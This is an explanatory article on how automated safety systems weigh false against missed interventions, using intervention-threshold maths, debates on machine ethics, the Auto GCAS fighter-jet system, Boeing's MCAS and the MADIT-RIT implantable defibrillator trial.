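# Trade-offs between values when automated systems decide about people's bodily safety

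## What an intervention decision is and where values conflict in it

An intervention decision is an automated system's choice whether to act or hold back. A car with automatic braking makes this choice whenever its sensors detect something in the road. An implanted defibrillator makes it when the wearer's heart begins to race, and some fighter aircraft make it when the pilot seems about to fly into the ground. These decisions affect physical integrity, which is a person's interest in staying alive, uninjured and free from bodily interference. Many legal systems protect this interest as a right.

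An automated system can injure someone by intervening as well as by not intervening. A car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind, and a defibrillator that shocks a healthy heart rhythm hurts its wearer. Designers therefore face value trade-offs, choices that give up some of one good to get more of another. Often both goods are kinds of safety, but in other cases safety competes with a person's freedom to act or with equal treatment.

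An escalator that can stop itself is a small example. A sensor detects the drag of a caught shoe or sleeve, and a controller halts the steps. Stopping may save a child's trapped foot, but a sudden stop can also throw people standing higher up, and an older rider who falls may break a hip. If the controller halts the steps for a plastic bag, it makes a false intervention, meaning that it acts when there is no danger. If it fails to halt them for a trapped foot, or halts them too late, it makes a missed intervention. A better sensor can reduce both errors, but with a given sensor, a designer who makes one error rarer makes the other more common.

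### The intervention threshold

To compare the two errors, engineers and doctors use expected harm, the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. Let p be the probability that the escalator has caught someone. Let F be the harm that a false intervention causes, and M the harm that a justified one prevents. Suppose for now that a justified stop prevents all the harm. Then:

- the expected harm of stopping is (1 − p) × F
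- the expected harm of running on is p × M

Stopping is better when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). F / (F + M) is the intervention threshold, the probability above which the system should act.

On an escalator in a shopping centre, F might be 2 and M might be 98 on some common scale of injury, which gives a threshold of 2 / 100, or 2%. If the controller estimates a 5% chance of a trapped foot, stopping has an expected harm of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and continuing has an expected harm of 0.05 × 98 = 4.9, so it should stop. On a slower escalator in a hospital, where many riders are frail and the machinery does less damage to a foot, F might be 20 and M might be 80, which raises the threshold to 20%. At the same 5% chance, stopping has an expected harm of 0.95 × 20 = 19 and continuing has an expected harm of 0.05 × 80 = 4, so the controller should keep the escalator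 running.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) builds on a framework that Pauker and Kassirer published almost fifty years earlier. The framework starts from how bad each of four outcomes is: treating a sick patient, treating a healthy one, leaving a sick one untreated and leaving a healthy one untreated. The threshold is 1 / (r + 1), where r is the extra harm of wrongly holding back divided by the extra harm of wrongly acting. With r = M / F, this is the escalator formula. Doctors follow the same pattern without doing the calculation. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start toxic chemotherapy.

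The simple formula makes assumptions that often fail in real systems. It assumes that a justified stop prevents all the harm, which is rarely true. In the hospital, riders fall on justified stops too. If those falls count as 20 units of harm and the foot has already suffered 10 by the time the steps halt, the stop prevents 50 units rather than 80, and the threshold rises from 20% to about 29%. The four-cost version can account for this because it includes the harm that remains after a correct action. The formula also assumes that the harms don't depend on the probability, but a firmly wedged foot both gives a clearer signal and suffers worse injury. *The threshold model revisited* treats such cases, in which probabilities and outcomes depend on each other, separately from the classic model. The most disputed assumption is that F and M can be measured on the same scale.

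Anyone who sets a threshold also sets a ratio between the harms. Rearranged, the formula gives M / F = (1 − t) / t for a threshold t. At a threshold of 2%, a missed intervention counts as 49 times as bad as a false one. At 20% the ratio is 4, and at 50% it is 1. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, apply this to prostate biopsies. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as a needless biopsy. They think few men would require a 50% risk, because that would make the two equally bad. An engineer who leaves a controller at a default threshold of 50% also treats the two harms as equal, perhaps without noticing.

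Working backwards also helps people who cannot put numbers on the harms. Nixon and colleagues give the example of a woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. A doctor can judge that it is not that much worse, and wait, without putting a number on either harm.

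### Five ways to build in the choice

A threshold is one of five common designs. Examples come from three works on machine ethics, the study of whether and how to give machines moral reasoning: *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* by Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* by van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), and *Making Moral Machines* by Formosa and Ryan.

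- Threshold: the system acts once a probability or a measured value passes a set point. Cave and colleagues imagine a monitor that offers a patient insulin when blood sugar reaches a fixed level.
- Strict priority order: a lower aim counts only once the system has met every higher one. The novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss, rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival.
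- Weighted cost function: the system adds up several aims, each multiplied by a weight, and picks the option with the lowest total. Formosa and Ryan describe a very simple one, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest.
- Hard constraint: the system may not cross a certain limit, whatever it would gain. In a factory that Cave and colleagues describe, all machines shut down when a person enters the production floor.
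- Handover: the system passes the decision to a human. Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its finding to the operator, who decides.

Under a strict priority order, the smallest gain on the top aim outweighs any gain on the lower ones. An escalator designed to put preventing trapped feet above everything else would stop at the faintest signal, and the repeated sudden stops would make riders fall. With a weighted cost function, by contrast, enough small gains can outweigh a grave injury. If the designer gives delay any weight at all, delaying enough commuters will count as much as crushing one person's foot.

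A hard constraint usually moves the weighing of values to another part of the decision. Cave and colleagues add to the factory rule the condition that the system must reliably recognise humans. If a camera is only 30% sure that the shape on the floor is a person, someone still has to set a threshold and decide whether 30% is enough.

Handover works only if a human is able to take over. *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a white paper from the British research network UK-RAS, applies the principle "ought implies can", which it attributes to Kant, to a captain who watches several remote-controlled ships from shore. The captain can be responsible for all the ships only if the operation lets him keep track of them all. Formosa and Ryan point out that emergency braking leaves no time to bring in a human.

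Designers can also combine these methods. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* reports Quanstrum and Hayward's proposal to replace a single threshold with two. Doctors recommend treatment above the upper threshold and advise against it below the lower one. In between, the patient can decide based on their own preferences. This combines thresholds with a handover, and it suits decisions that can wait for the person's answer.

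### Why people dispute the choice

Some people deny that the harms can be measured on one scale. Nixon and colleagues report that critics raised this objection to Pauker and Kassirer's framework soon after it appeared. Cave and colleagues give the philosophical version, value pluralism, which holds that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. On this view, the possible actions are only partially ordered, so for some pairs neither action is better and the two are not equal either. If this is right, a correct value of F / (F + M) sometimes does not exist. The escalator must still stop or run on, so whoever programs it needs a rule, and that rule will look arbitrary to anyone who weighs the values differently. Some people go further and hold that human lives may not be offset against each other at all, as Germany does in its rules for self-driving cars.

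The formula is also disputed because it adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. The foot belongs to a child and the hip to a pensioner who was nowhere near the gap. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, call this risk transfer and argue that it needs its own justification even where total risk falls. Their example is a self-driving car that has fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid a crash. Smaller pedestrians would then bear a disproportionate share of the remaining risk, and they may not know about the rule, in which case they cannot have consented to it. Vaccination programmes also lower overall deaths although the vaccine harms a few vulnerable people, and societies have often accepted them. This suggests that some risk transfers can be defended, but it does not show which ones.

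People tend to forgive a driver who makes a split-second decision to swerve the wrong way in a crash. Months before any crash, a developer decides how an automated car will respond, and Menon and Alexander expect the public to hold that decision to a higher standard. The decision then applies in every copy of the product. Cave and colleagues warn that a minor but systematic mistake can become serious across a global fleet, and that one group's values can spread the same way, even when its programmers never intended it. However, a rule in software is easier to inspect and correct than the habits of a million drivers.

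The probability of danger is also uncertain. Many systems measure force, speed or heart rate, and the probability that a given reading indicates danger depends on how common the danger is. Suppose a certain drag on an escalator's steps is 20 times as likely when something is trapped as when nothing is. The probability of trapping at that reading is about 2% at a site where something is trapped in 1 in 1,000 of the moments the controller examines, and about 17% where the rate is 1 in 100. A manufacturer who sets the escalator to stop at that reading at both sites has chosen a harm ratio of roughly 50 to 1 for the first and 5 to 1 for the second. Few manufacturers will know the rate at each site, so even people who agree on F and M can disagree about when the machine should act.

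The remaining question is who may choose. Formosa and Ryan list users, manufacturers and regulators as candidates for setting a car's ethical preferences. All three have drawbacks, since users will tend to favour themselves, manufacturers have an interest in sales, and regulators must write one rule for people who disagree. Menon and Alexander find no consensus on the right ethics for such systems and expect acceptable behaviour to vary between societies and between fields of use. Cave and colleagues are a little more hopeful, because courts, votes and public consultations already produce compromises that people accept without agreeing in principle. Whoever chooses may also have to answer for any resulting harm, so every candidate has a reason to leave the choice to someone else.

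### The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable

British safety practice already requires engineers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An engineer may leave out a measure if the money, time and trouble it takes would be far out of proportion to the risk it removes, so the duty itself includes a trade-off between safety and these burdens. Professional codes can sound stricter. Under the principles that the UK-RAS Network cites, engineers must hold the health and safety of others paramount. Taken literally, that gives safety strict priority over every other value, and nobody could justify running an escalator next to a staircase.

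ALARP is less helpful when one risk has to rise so that another can fall. Menon and Alexander note that nuclear industry standards discuss such balancing, but that many safety documents elsewhere require only that the total risk be low enough. They describe several ways to strike the balance. Under "fairness in improvement", designers try to cut every risk by a similar amount. Under "fairness in outcome", they aim for a similar level of risk everywhere, so they reduce the gravest risks first. For the escalator, designers following the first policy would put some effort into the gap and some into making the stop gentler, while those following the second might put all of it into whichever hazard injures people worse. Both policies can satisfy ALARP, but they protect different riders.

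ALARP takes the cost of a safety measure into account, but Menon and Alexander argue that it does not let designers accept more danger in return for a benefit outside safety, such as better protection against hackers. They propose that developers write an "ethics case" alongside the usual safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe), stating which risks they chose to reduce and why. This would put the choice in writing, where the people exposed to the risk could object to it, though it would not settle who ought to bear that risk.

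### Whether machines should make moral judgements at all

A machine could do everything described so far without moral reasoning. Cave and colleagues distinguish between an "ethical machine" that behaves acceptably and one that works out moral questions for itself. Their imagined insulin monitor may solve a hard factual problem by inferring blood sugar from camera images, but the moral part is a single rule that someone else wrote. They see a case for moral reasoning where people cannot write a general and fully specific rule and where situations vary too much to list in advance. Examples can include balancing false alarms against misses, or a care robot having to learn when a patient's health should outweigh the patient's refusal of medicine. A machine that reasons morally might also explain its reasons, which would let people challenge them.

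Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the project of building moral machines. They examine six reasons its advocates give, including that moral machines are inevitable, would prevent harm and would earn public trust, and find none sufficient. To prevent harm, they recommend ordinary engineering, such as sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers. If a robot is too complex to predict, its makers can restrict where it operates, just as people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. They also find it inconsistent to promote moral machines because robots are unpredictable while promising that the public will trust them. They want academics and policymakers to speak of "safe robots", and they call for a moratorium on selling any robot that supposedly reasons about ethics.

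Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough when one person's safety conflicts with another's, when safety conflicts with someone's autonomy, or when a machine could prevent harm but was built only to avoid causing it. They argue that the machine has to make the judgement when a human cannot step in quickly enough. They agree that some devices, such as toasters, only need to be safe.

The lift door is a persuasive example largely because F is close to zero. A door that reopens for nothing delays people by only a few seconds, so its threshold can sit near zero and nobody has to weigh anything. The escalator is different because "make it safe" leaves open whose safety comes first, and Formosa and Ryan have the stronger argument on that point. But that doesn't mean the escalator must reason, since a person can choose a threshold of 2% or 20% in advance and the controller then only has to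 compare two numbers.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a harder case. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car stops the engine from starting. They use the case to show how much context the right decision requires, and so how risky it is to let a machine overrule a person. Yet the lock that fails her applies a simple fixed limit, and they recommend simple safety devices of this kind elsewhere. An override button would help her, but other drunk drivers could press it too. A car designed to assess her situation might also help, or it might misjudge it. Cave and colleagues warn that even sound reasoning goes wrong when it starts from false information, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the practice they need when they have to take over the hardest ones at short notice. The best design depends largely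 on how many situations like hers designers can foresee and write a rule for. Cave and colleagues leave it to further research to establish when moral reasoning would improve a machine's decisions and when it would fail.

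## A fighter jet that takes control from its pilot

Designers can foresee some deadly situations well enough to write a fixed rule for them. One is a working fighter jet flying into the ground because its pilot has fainted, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. Aviation specialists call this controlled flight into terrain, and it causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Wetsig in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over the controls for a few seconds, flies the jet away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and on the newer F-35 since 2019.

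Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The turn made his body weigh over eight times as much as usual and drained the blood from his brain. His F-16 dropped from over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor called over the radio for him to recover. Then Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb. A warning could not have helped him, because he was unconscious.

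### How the system recovers the aircraft

Auto GCAS repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. It works out the jet's position, speed and attitude (which way up it is and where its nose points) from satellite positioning and other sensors.
2. It looks up the surrounding ground in a stored digital map. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides from 2009, explains that the software scans an area ahead of the jet and keeps only the highest point at each distance.
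3. It predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
4. It compares this path with the terrain. If the path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing.
5. Once the path would no longer clear that margin, an autopilot flies the recovery.
6. When the jet is safely climbing, the system returns control to the pilot.

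The comparison in step 4 delays the takeover until the last possible moment. A jet can dive straight at a mountain for some time without triggering the system, as long as a hard pull would still avoid a crash.

Height alone would be a poor trigger for taking control. A jet with 300 metres to spare has 30 seconds left if it is sinking at 10 metres per second, but only 1.5 seconds if it is diving at 200. Skoog, who managed the flight-test project at NASA, therefore recommends measuring safety in time rather than distance.

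The pilot also gets some notice before a takeover. On the head-up display, the glass panel in the pilot's line of sight, two arrow shapes move towards each other and meet when the takeover is due. A pilot who is awake can pull up before then. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, also mentions an override.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in strict order of priority:

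1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in air combat and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions with the ground is the main purpose of Auto GCAS, but it ranks last among the system's priorities for a practical reason. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, often when nothing was wrong. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, cite a 2011 finding that pilots soon tuned the warnings out or switched the systems off. Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off too. The FAA VAIL Project, in *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, argues that a system that keeps interfering will be switched off and protect nobody. It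 adds that needless climbs could distract or disorient a pilot.

A system that interferes less can save more lives, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one version would prevent 98 out of 100 crashes if it were always on, but it annoys pilots so much that they keep it on for only half of their dangerous flying, so it prevents about 49. Another version holds back whenever it is in doubt and would prevent only 90, but pilots never turn it off, so it achieves that full number. A threshold calculated for one decision at a time doesn't account for how a false intervention affects the pilot's willingness to keep the system on.

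The order also reflects the Air Force's desire for its jets to complete their missions. A fighter that suddenly climbs during an attack fails at its task even if the pilot never gets annoyed enough to turn the system off. "Do not impede" is therefore more than a means of preventing crashes, and designers would have a reason to keep it even if pilots had no off switch. The order combines a prediction about pilots' behaviour with a decision about how much safety to give up for military effectiveness.

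The order is also less strict than it looks. A 5 g pull always carries some risk, so Skoog's version requires only "reasonable certainty" that a manoeuvre will not make matters worse. That certainty still needs a threshold, as the factory shutdown rule does.

### When the order decides

In a hypothetical case, a pilot is flying low through a valley at night, with another jet just above. The satellite signal has failed, so the computer can locate the jet only to within a kilometre. In part of that area, the jet would have to climb immediately to avoid a ridge. Elsewhere the ground is flat. There is a 20% chance that the ridge is ahead, and hitting it would kill the pilot. A sudden climb would avoid the ridge but has a 2% chance of killing someone in a collision with the other jet.

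Holding back has an expected harm of 0.2 deaths and climbing 0.02, so a system that minimised expected harm would climb. Under the three requirements, the system must first establish with reasonable certainty that climbing will not make things worse. It can't do this without a reliable position, so it holds back. The decision doesn't take preventing the crash into account, even though holding back leaves the pilot with a one in five chance of dying.

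The best defence of this result is that the 20% is unrealistic. A computer that has lost its position may have no reliable probability to use, and if it acted on poor data it might pull the jet up sharply every few minutes. Not intervening is easier to defend when the attitude data is in doubt. If the jet is upside down and the system treats it as upright, a hard pull will fly it into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project gives this as a reason for the system to inhibit itself when it cannot verify the attitude.

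FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that an F-16V vanished off Taiwan's east coast during a night mission on 6 January 2026. The pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, had reported a mission computer fault that stopped him from seeing his flight path or altitude. His jet did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan's air force urged the United States to speed up installation. But a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, told NOWnews in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the same computer, so it would not have worked even if installed.

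A month earlier, another Taiwanese F-16V pilot had passed out in a hard turn, and his jet had fallen from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before radio calls from a fellow pilot woke him. The jet was working normally, as far as the report shows. Auto GCAS is much better suited to that kind of emergency.

### Test flights and confirmed saves

Skoog reports 22 years of work on the system in a research F-16, with over 2,500 automatic recoveries and more than 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995 the system saved the research aircraft. A further test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic climbs, with no failures according to Shapiro. If those climbs were a random sample of real emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18%.

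The tests were not a random sample, and safety limited what the crews could try. Skoog's plan for tests over smooth terrain started with recoveries that left at least 4 seconds before it would be too late to pull up. Crews then worked down to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. The engineers relied on simulation to predict how recoveries would go.

Lockheed Martin gives the highest published count of saves, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, on an undated page. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The latest clearly dated count is from 2021, when Wetsig reported 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020.

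Investigators count a save only if they judge that the pilot would not have recovered alone. In the student's case, his instructor did not know at first whether the student or the system had pulled the jet up. They worked it out afterwards from a recording of the head-up display. The counts also leave out needless takeovers, so they cover only one side of the trade-off.

The FAA VAIL Project says that no F-16 with Auto GCAS had a controlled flight into terrain in more than eight years of service. This record is impressive, but the system does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which Wetsig says cause about 24% of F-16 losses. The US Navy now plans to install the system on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

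### What made test pilots trust it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the arrows on the display and the recovery maneuver, which resembled what they had trained to do.

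The engineers had built the system around the pilots' own sense of timing. In earlier tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their personal limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From these flights the engineers worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where a takeover would no longer bother the pilot and the last point where a full-strength recovery would still clear the ground. If a pilot would normally pull up two seconds before it was too late, the system has those two seconds to act.

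Within that window, the system can prevent the crash without impeding the pilot, which is a large part of why Auto GCAS works so well on fighters. Pilots rarely have a good reason to go past the point where only a violent pull can save them. The pilots wanted the recovery to be aggressive as well as late, because an early, gentle climb interrupts them when they could still have done better themselves.

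Too much trust can also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may fly more recklessly if they expect the system to save them, and that the arrows could help them judge how close to the ground they can go. Their study did not measure whether this happens.

It was also a small study of test pilots who knew the system well, and Skoog co-wrote it. It shows what these pilots said about trust, but not how often ordinary squadron pilots switch the system off. The argument that pilots lose protection because they switch off a system that annoys them is plausible and fits experience with warning systems, but the interviews cannot show how many deaths this causes.

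### The FAA evaluation for light aircraft

Private flying has far more fatal accidents than airline travel. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents in American general aviation, saving about 110 lives a year. For the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they tested a NASA system tuned for the Cessna 172, a common small aeroplane. A Cessna climbs poorly but can turn tightly, so the software checks a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It acts only when the last manoeuvre that is still safe is about to become unsafe.

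To measure protection, the researchers simulated 64,493 flights over an area of plains and mountains in southern California. An autopilot steered the aircraft towards the ground from random starting conditions, and the system had to prevent a crash. The system intervened 49,804 times and the aircraft still crashed in 771 of those cases, a protection rate of 98.45%. Failures were more common in the mountains and at low speed.

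To measure nuisance, the researchers fed the software 8,241 segments of recorded flights by real Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport near Los Angeles, totalling 3,377 hours. The software would have taken over 6,757 times, about twice per flight hour, with at least one takeover in 34.05% of the segments. The researchers judged some of these takeovers to be justified, for example when a pilot was practising emergency landings. Most were unjustified and clustered around runways, where pilots approach the ground on purpose. A sudden climb or turn just before landing could itself cause an accident, so these false interventions threaten "do no harm" as well as "do not impede".

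The software already ignores apparent dangers inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In a test on flights from March 2021, this reduced takeovers from 3,482 to 1,819 and raised the share of segments without a takeover from 40% to 66%. Many of the remaining takeovers happened just outside the rectangles. Hook and colleagues suggest ignoring dangers within a set distance of a runway instead. This would prevent more false interventions but leave pilots unprotected over a larger area.

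The map also reflects a choice between acting too early and acting too late. The software saves memory by simplifying the terrain into tiles, and it places each tile above the highest ground inside it. The map was typically about 15 feet too high in the test area, so the system tends to act slightly early.

Both results need some caution. The flight recordings contain no bank angles, so the researchers estimated them and ignored the wind. Some recorded altitudes were wrong. The protection rate comes from simulated dives, which may differ from real crashes. The report's chapter on protection also shares its title with a conference paper, *Evaluating a Ground Collision Avoidance System Using Simulation Based Techniques*, which a repository lists as withdrawn.

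Still, even if the estimate of one takeover every half hour were several times too high, there would be far too many takeovers. Hook and colleagues conclude that this version leans towards high protection and high nuisance, and that designers may need to give up some protection. The Air Force's order of priorities would require them to do so.

### Designing out the nuisance

Auto GCAS predicts a whole recovery path again and again, which takes a lot of computing. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, propose a method that needs only the aircraft's current state. They define a nuisance-free recovery by two conditions:

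- Timely: the smallest height above the ground during the recovery equals the chosen safety margin, so the aircraft does not pull up earlier than necessary.
- Aggressive: at least one control stays at its permitted limit until the aircraft reaches that closest point.

Their method uses a control barrier function, a formula that stays at or above zero as long as the aircraft is safe. In a simplified version, let b be the aircraft's height above the safety margin, v the rate at which b changes, and a the upward acceleration. The controller requires a + k₁v + k₀b ≥ 0, where k₁ and k₀ are numbers the designer picks.

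Suppose k₁ is 1, k₀ is 0.25 and the jet is diving at 200 metres per second, so v is −200. At 1,000 metres above the margin, the formula requires a to be at least −50, which the dive already satisfies. At 800 metres it requires at least 0, and at 600 metres at least 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity. With these fixed numbers, the system would start with a gentle pull and gradually increase it. Pilots dislike such early interference, so Altunkaya and Özkol adjust the formula to the jet's pitch, bank and speed to make the system intervene later and harder. A separate check keeps the commands within limits such as the angle at which the wings stall, which serves the "do no harm" requirement.

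In simulations of an F-16, the method prevented a crash in 849 of 850 random dives, and the researchers report no nuisance activations. They count a recovery as nuisance-free if it meets their mathematical definition, but simulated dives cannot show whether pilots would find it acceptable.

### Would the order have ruled out MCAS?

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner also had a system that moved the controls without pilot input. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s close to a stall, when the wings begin to lose lift. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

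On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor wrongly indicated that the angle was far too large, so MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected it, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The original MCAS fails "do no harm" as Skoog defines it. It relied on one sensor, which was not enough to make it reasonably certain that pushing the nose down would help. Checking the second sensor would have revealed that the two disagreed, and Auto GCAS is supposed not to act in that situation. MCAS also fails "do not impede", because it kept overriding pilots who were awake and trying to climb. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot has almost run out of time and then returns control. It also shows pilots when it is about to act, whereas Boeing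 had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

However, writing the three requirements at the top of the design document might not have been enough. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within seconds, so its engineers could have argued that MCAS did no harm. The order of the requirements rules out the design only if engineers also consider what happens when a sensor fails and the crew is slow or confused.

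Boeing's later redesign comes much closer to meeting the first two requirements. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it cannot push harder than the pilots can pull back. When the sensors disagree, the pilots have to fly without it, but a crew that is awake can usually keep an airliner away from a stall. Leaving MCAS off is much less dangerous than failing to act in a diving F-16 with an unconscious pilot, so Boeing had even less reason to let the original MCAS act on a single sensor.

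## An implanted defibrillator that decides when to shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) detects dangerously fast heart rhythms and stops them with electricity. A pilot can switch off Auto GCAS in flight, but people with an ICD usually have no switch and must ask a doctor or technician to change what the device does. Some have already survived a dangerous rhythm, and doctors call their treatment secondary prevention. In primary prevention, the person has a diseased heart but has never had a life-threatening rhythm, so the device may be in the body for years without needing to treat one.

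### From heartbeat to shock

An ICD decides in five steps, without asking the wearer or a doctor:

1. It senses the heartbeat and measures the rate.
2. It compares the rate with limits that a doctor has programmed. Each range of rates, or zone, has its own rules.
3. In some zones it also classifies the rhythm, for example by the shape of the electrical signal. Fast rhythms that start in the lower chambers of the heart, the ventricles, can kill. Those that start higher up, including the normal racing of the heart during exercise, are usually much less dangerous.
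4. It waits for a set time or number of beats, in case the rhythm ends by itself.
5. If the rhythm continues, the device usually tries antitachycardia pacing first, a burst of small, rapid pulses that can end the rhythm painlessly. If pacing fails, it gives a shock.

The most dangerous rhythm is ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood. Ventricular tachycardia is fast but more orderly. It ranges from rhythms that patients tolerate to rhythms that lead to death (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026, *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*). Heart rate is only a rough guide to which kind a patient has. The strength of the heart and the body's demand for blood at that moment also matter (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023, *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*).

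A needless shock hurts and comes without warning. *Quality of Life in Patients with an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* describes patients who become anxious or depressed, or who avoid exercise, work or driving because they fear another shock. Shocks may also weaken the heart muscle. Pacing is painless, but it can turn a stable tachycardia into a faster one or into fibrillation. But if the device waits too long, the patient may faint at the wheel or on a ladder, and untreated fibrillation is usually fatal.

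For years doctors gave more weight to the danger of waiting. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed that only low heart-rate limits and short waits could prevent sudden death, so they accepted more needless shocks.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested that belief. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 primary-prevention patients who were receiving a new device to one of three ways of programming it. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial. The table shows how long the device waited before treating a fast rhythm under each.

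| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500 patients) | Delayed (486 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | no treatment, monitoring only | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 and above | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The main outcome was a patient's first inappropriate therapy, meaning pacing or a shock for a fast rhythm that did not come from the ventricles. An independent panel judged every treatment. Average follow-up was 1.4 years. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* gives these results, to which the table adds the hazard ratios against conventional programming in brackets:

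| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% (0.21) | 5% (0.24) |
| First appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Death from any cause | 6.6% | 3.2% (0.45) | 4.3% (0.56) |
| First fainting episode | 4.5% | 4.4% (1.32) | 4.5% (1.09) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups. The 0.21 means that patients with high-rate programming had their first inappropriate therapy at about a fifth of the conventional rate. For death, the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 runs from 0.24 to 0.85, so high-rate programming very probably lowered mortality in this trial. The interval around 0.56 runs from 0.30 to 1.02, which includes 1, the value for no effect, so the trial does not establish that delayed programming saved lives. But it is good evidence that the delay did not cause many deaths, since the top of the interval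 is only a 2% increase in the death rate.

Appropriate therapy, meaning treatment for a real ventricular rhythm, also fell, from 22 in 100 patients under conventional programming to 9 in 100 under high-rate programming. Because the researchers assigned patients at random, dangerous rhythms should have been about equally common in each group. So in roughly 13 of every 100 patients, the conventional settings treated a ventricular rhythm that the high-rate settings would have left alone, and deaths did not rise under the high-rate settings. Many of these rhythms probably stopped by themselves.

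The result for fainting is less certain. The percentages are almost equal, but the trial was too small to exclude a doubling of the risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* reports confidence intervals of 0.71 to 2.47 for high-rate programming and 0.58 to 2.05 for delayed programming.

### Why fewer patients died

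Nobody has established why mortality fell. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the results noticeably. The researchers suspected that fewer inappropriate shocks meant less damage to the heart, but they wanted more research, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, a news report from the meeting where they presented the trial. However, most of the therapies that the new settings prevented were pacing rather than shocks, so the American College of Cardiology's review suggests that inappropriate pacing may be more harmful than doctors had thought.

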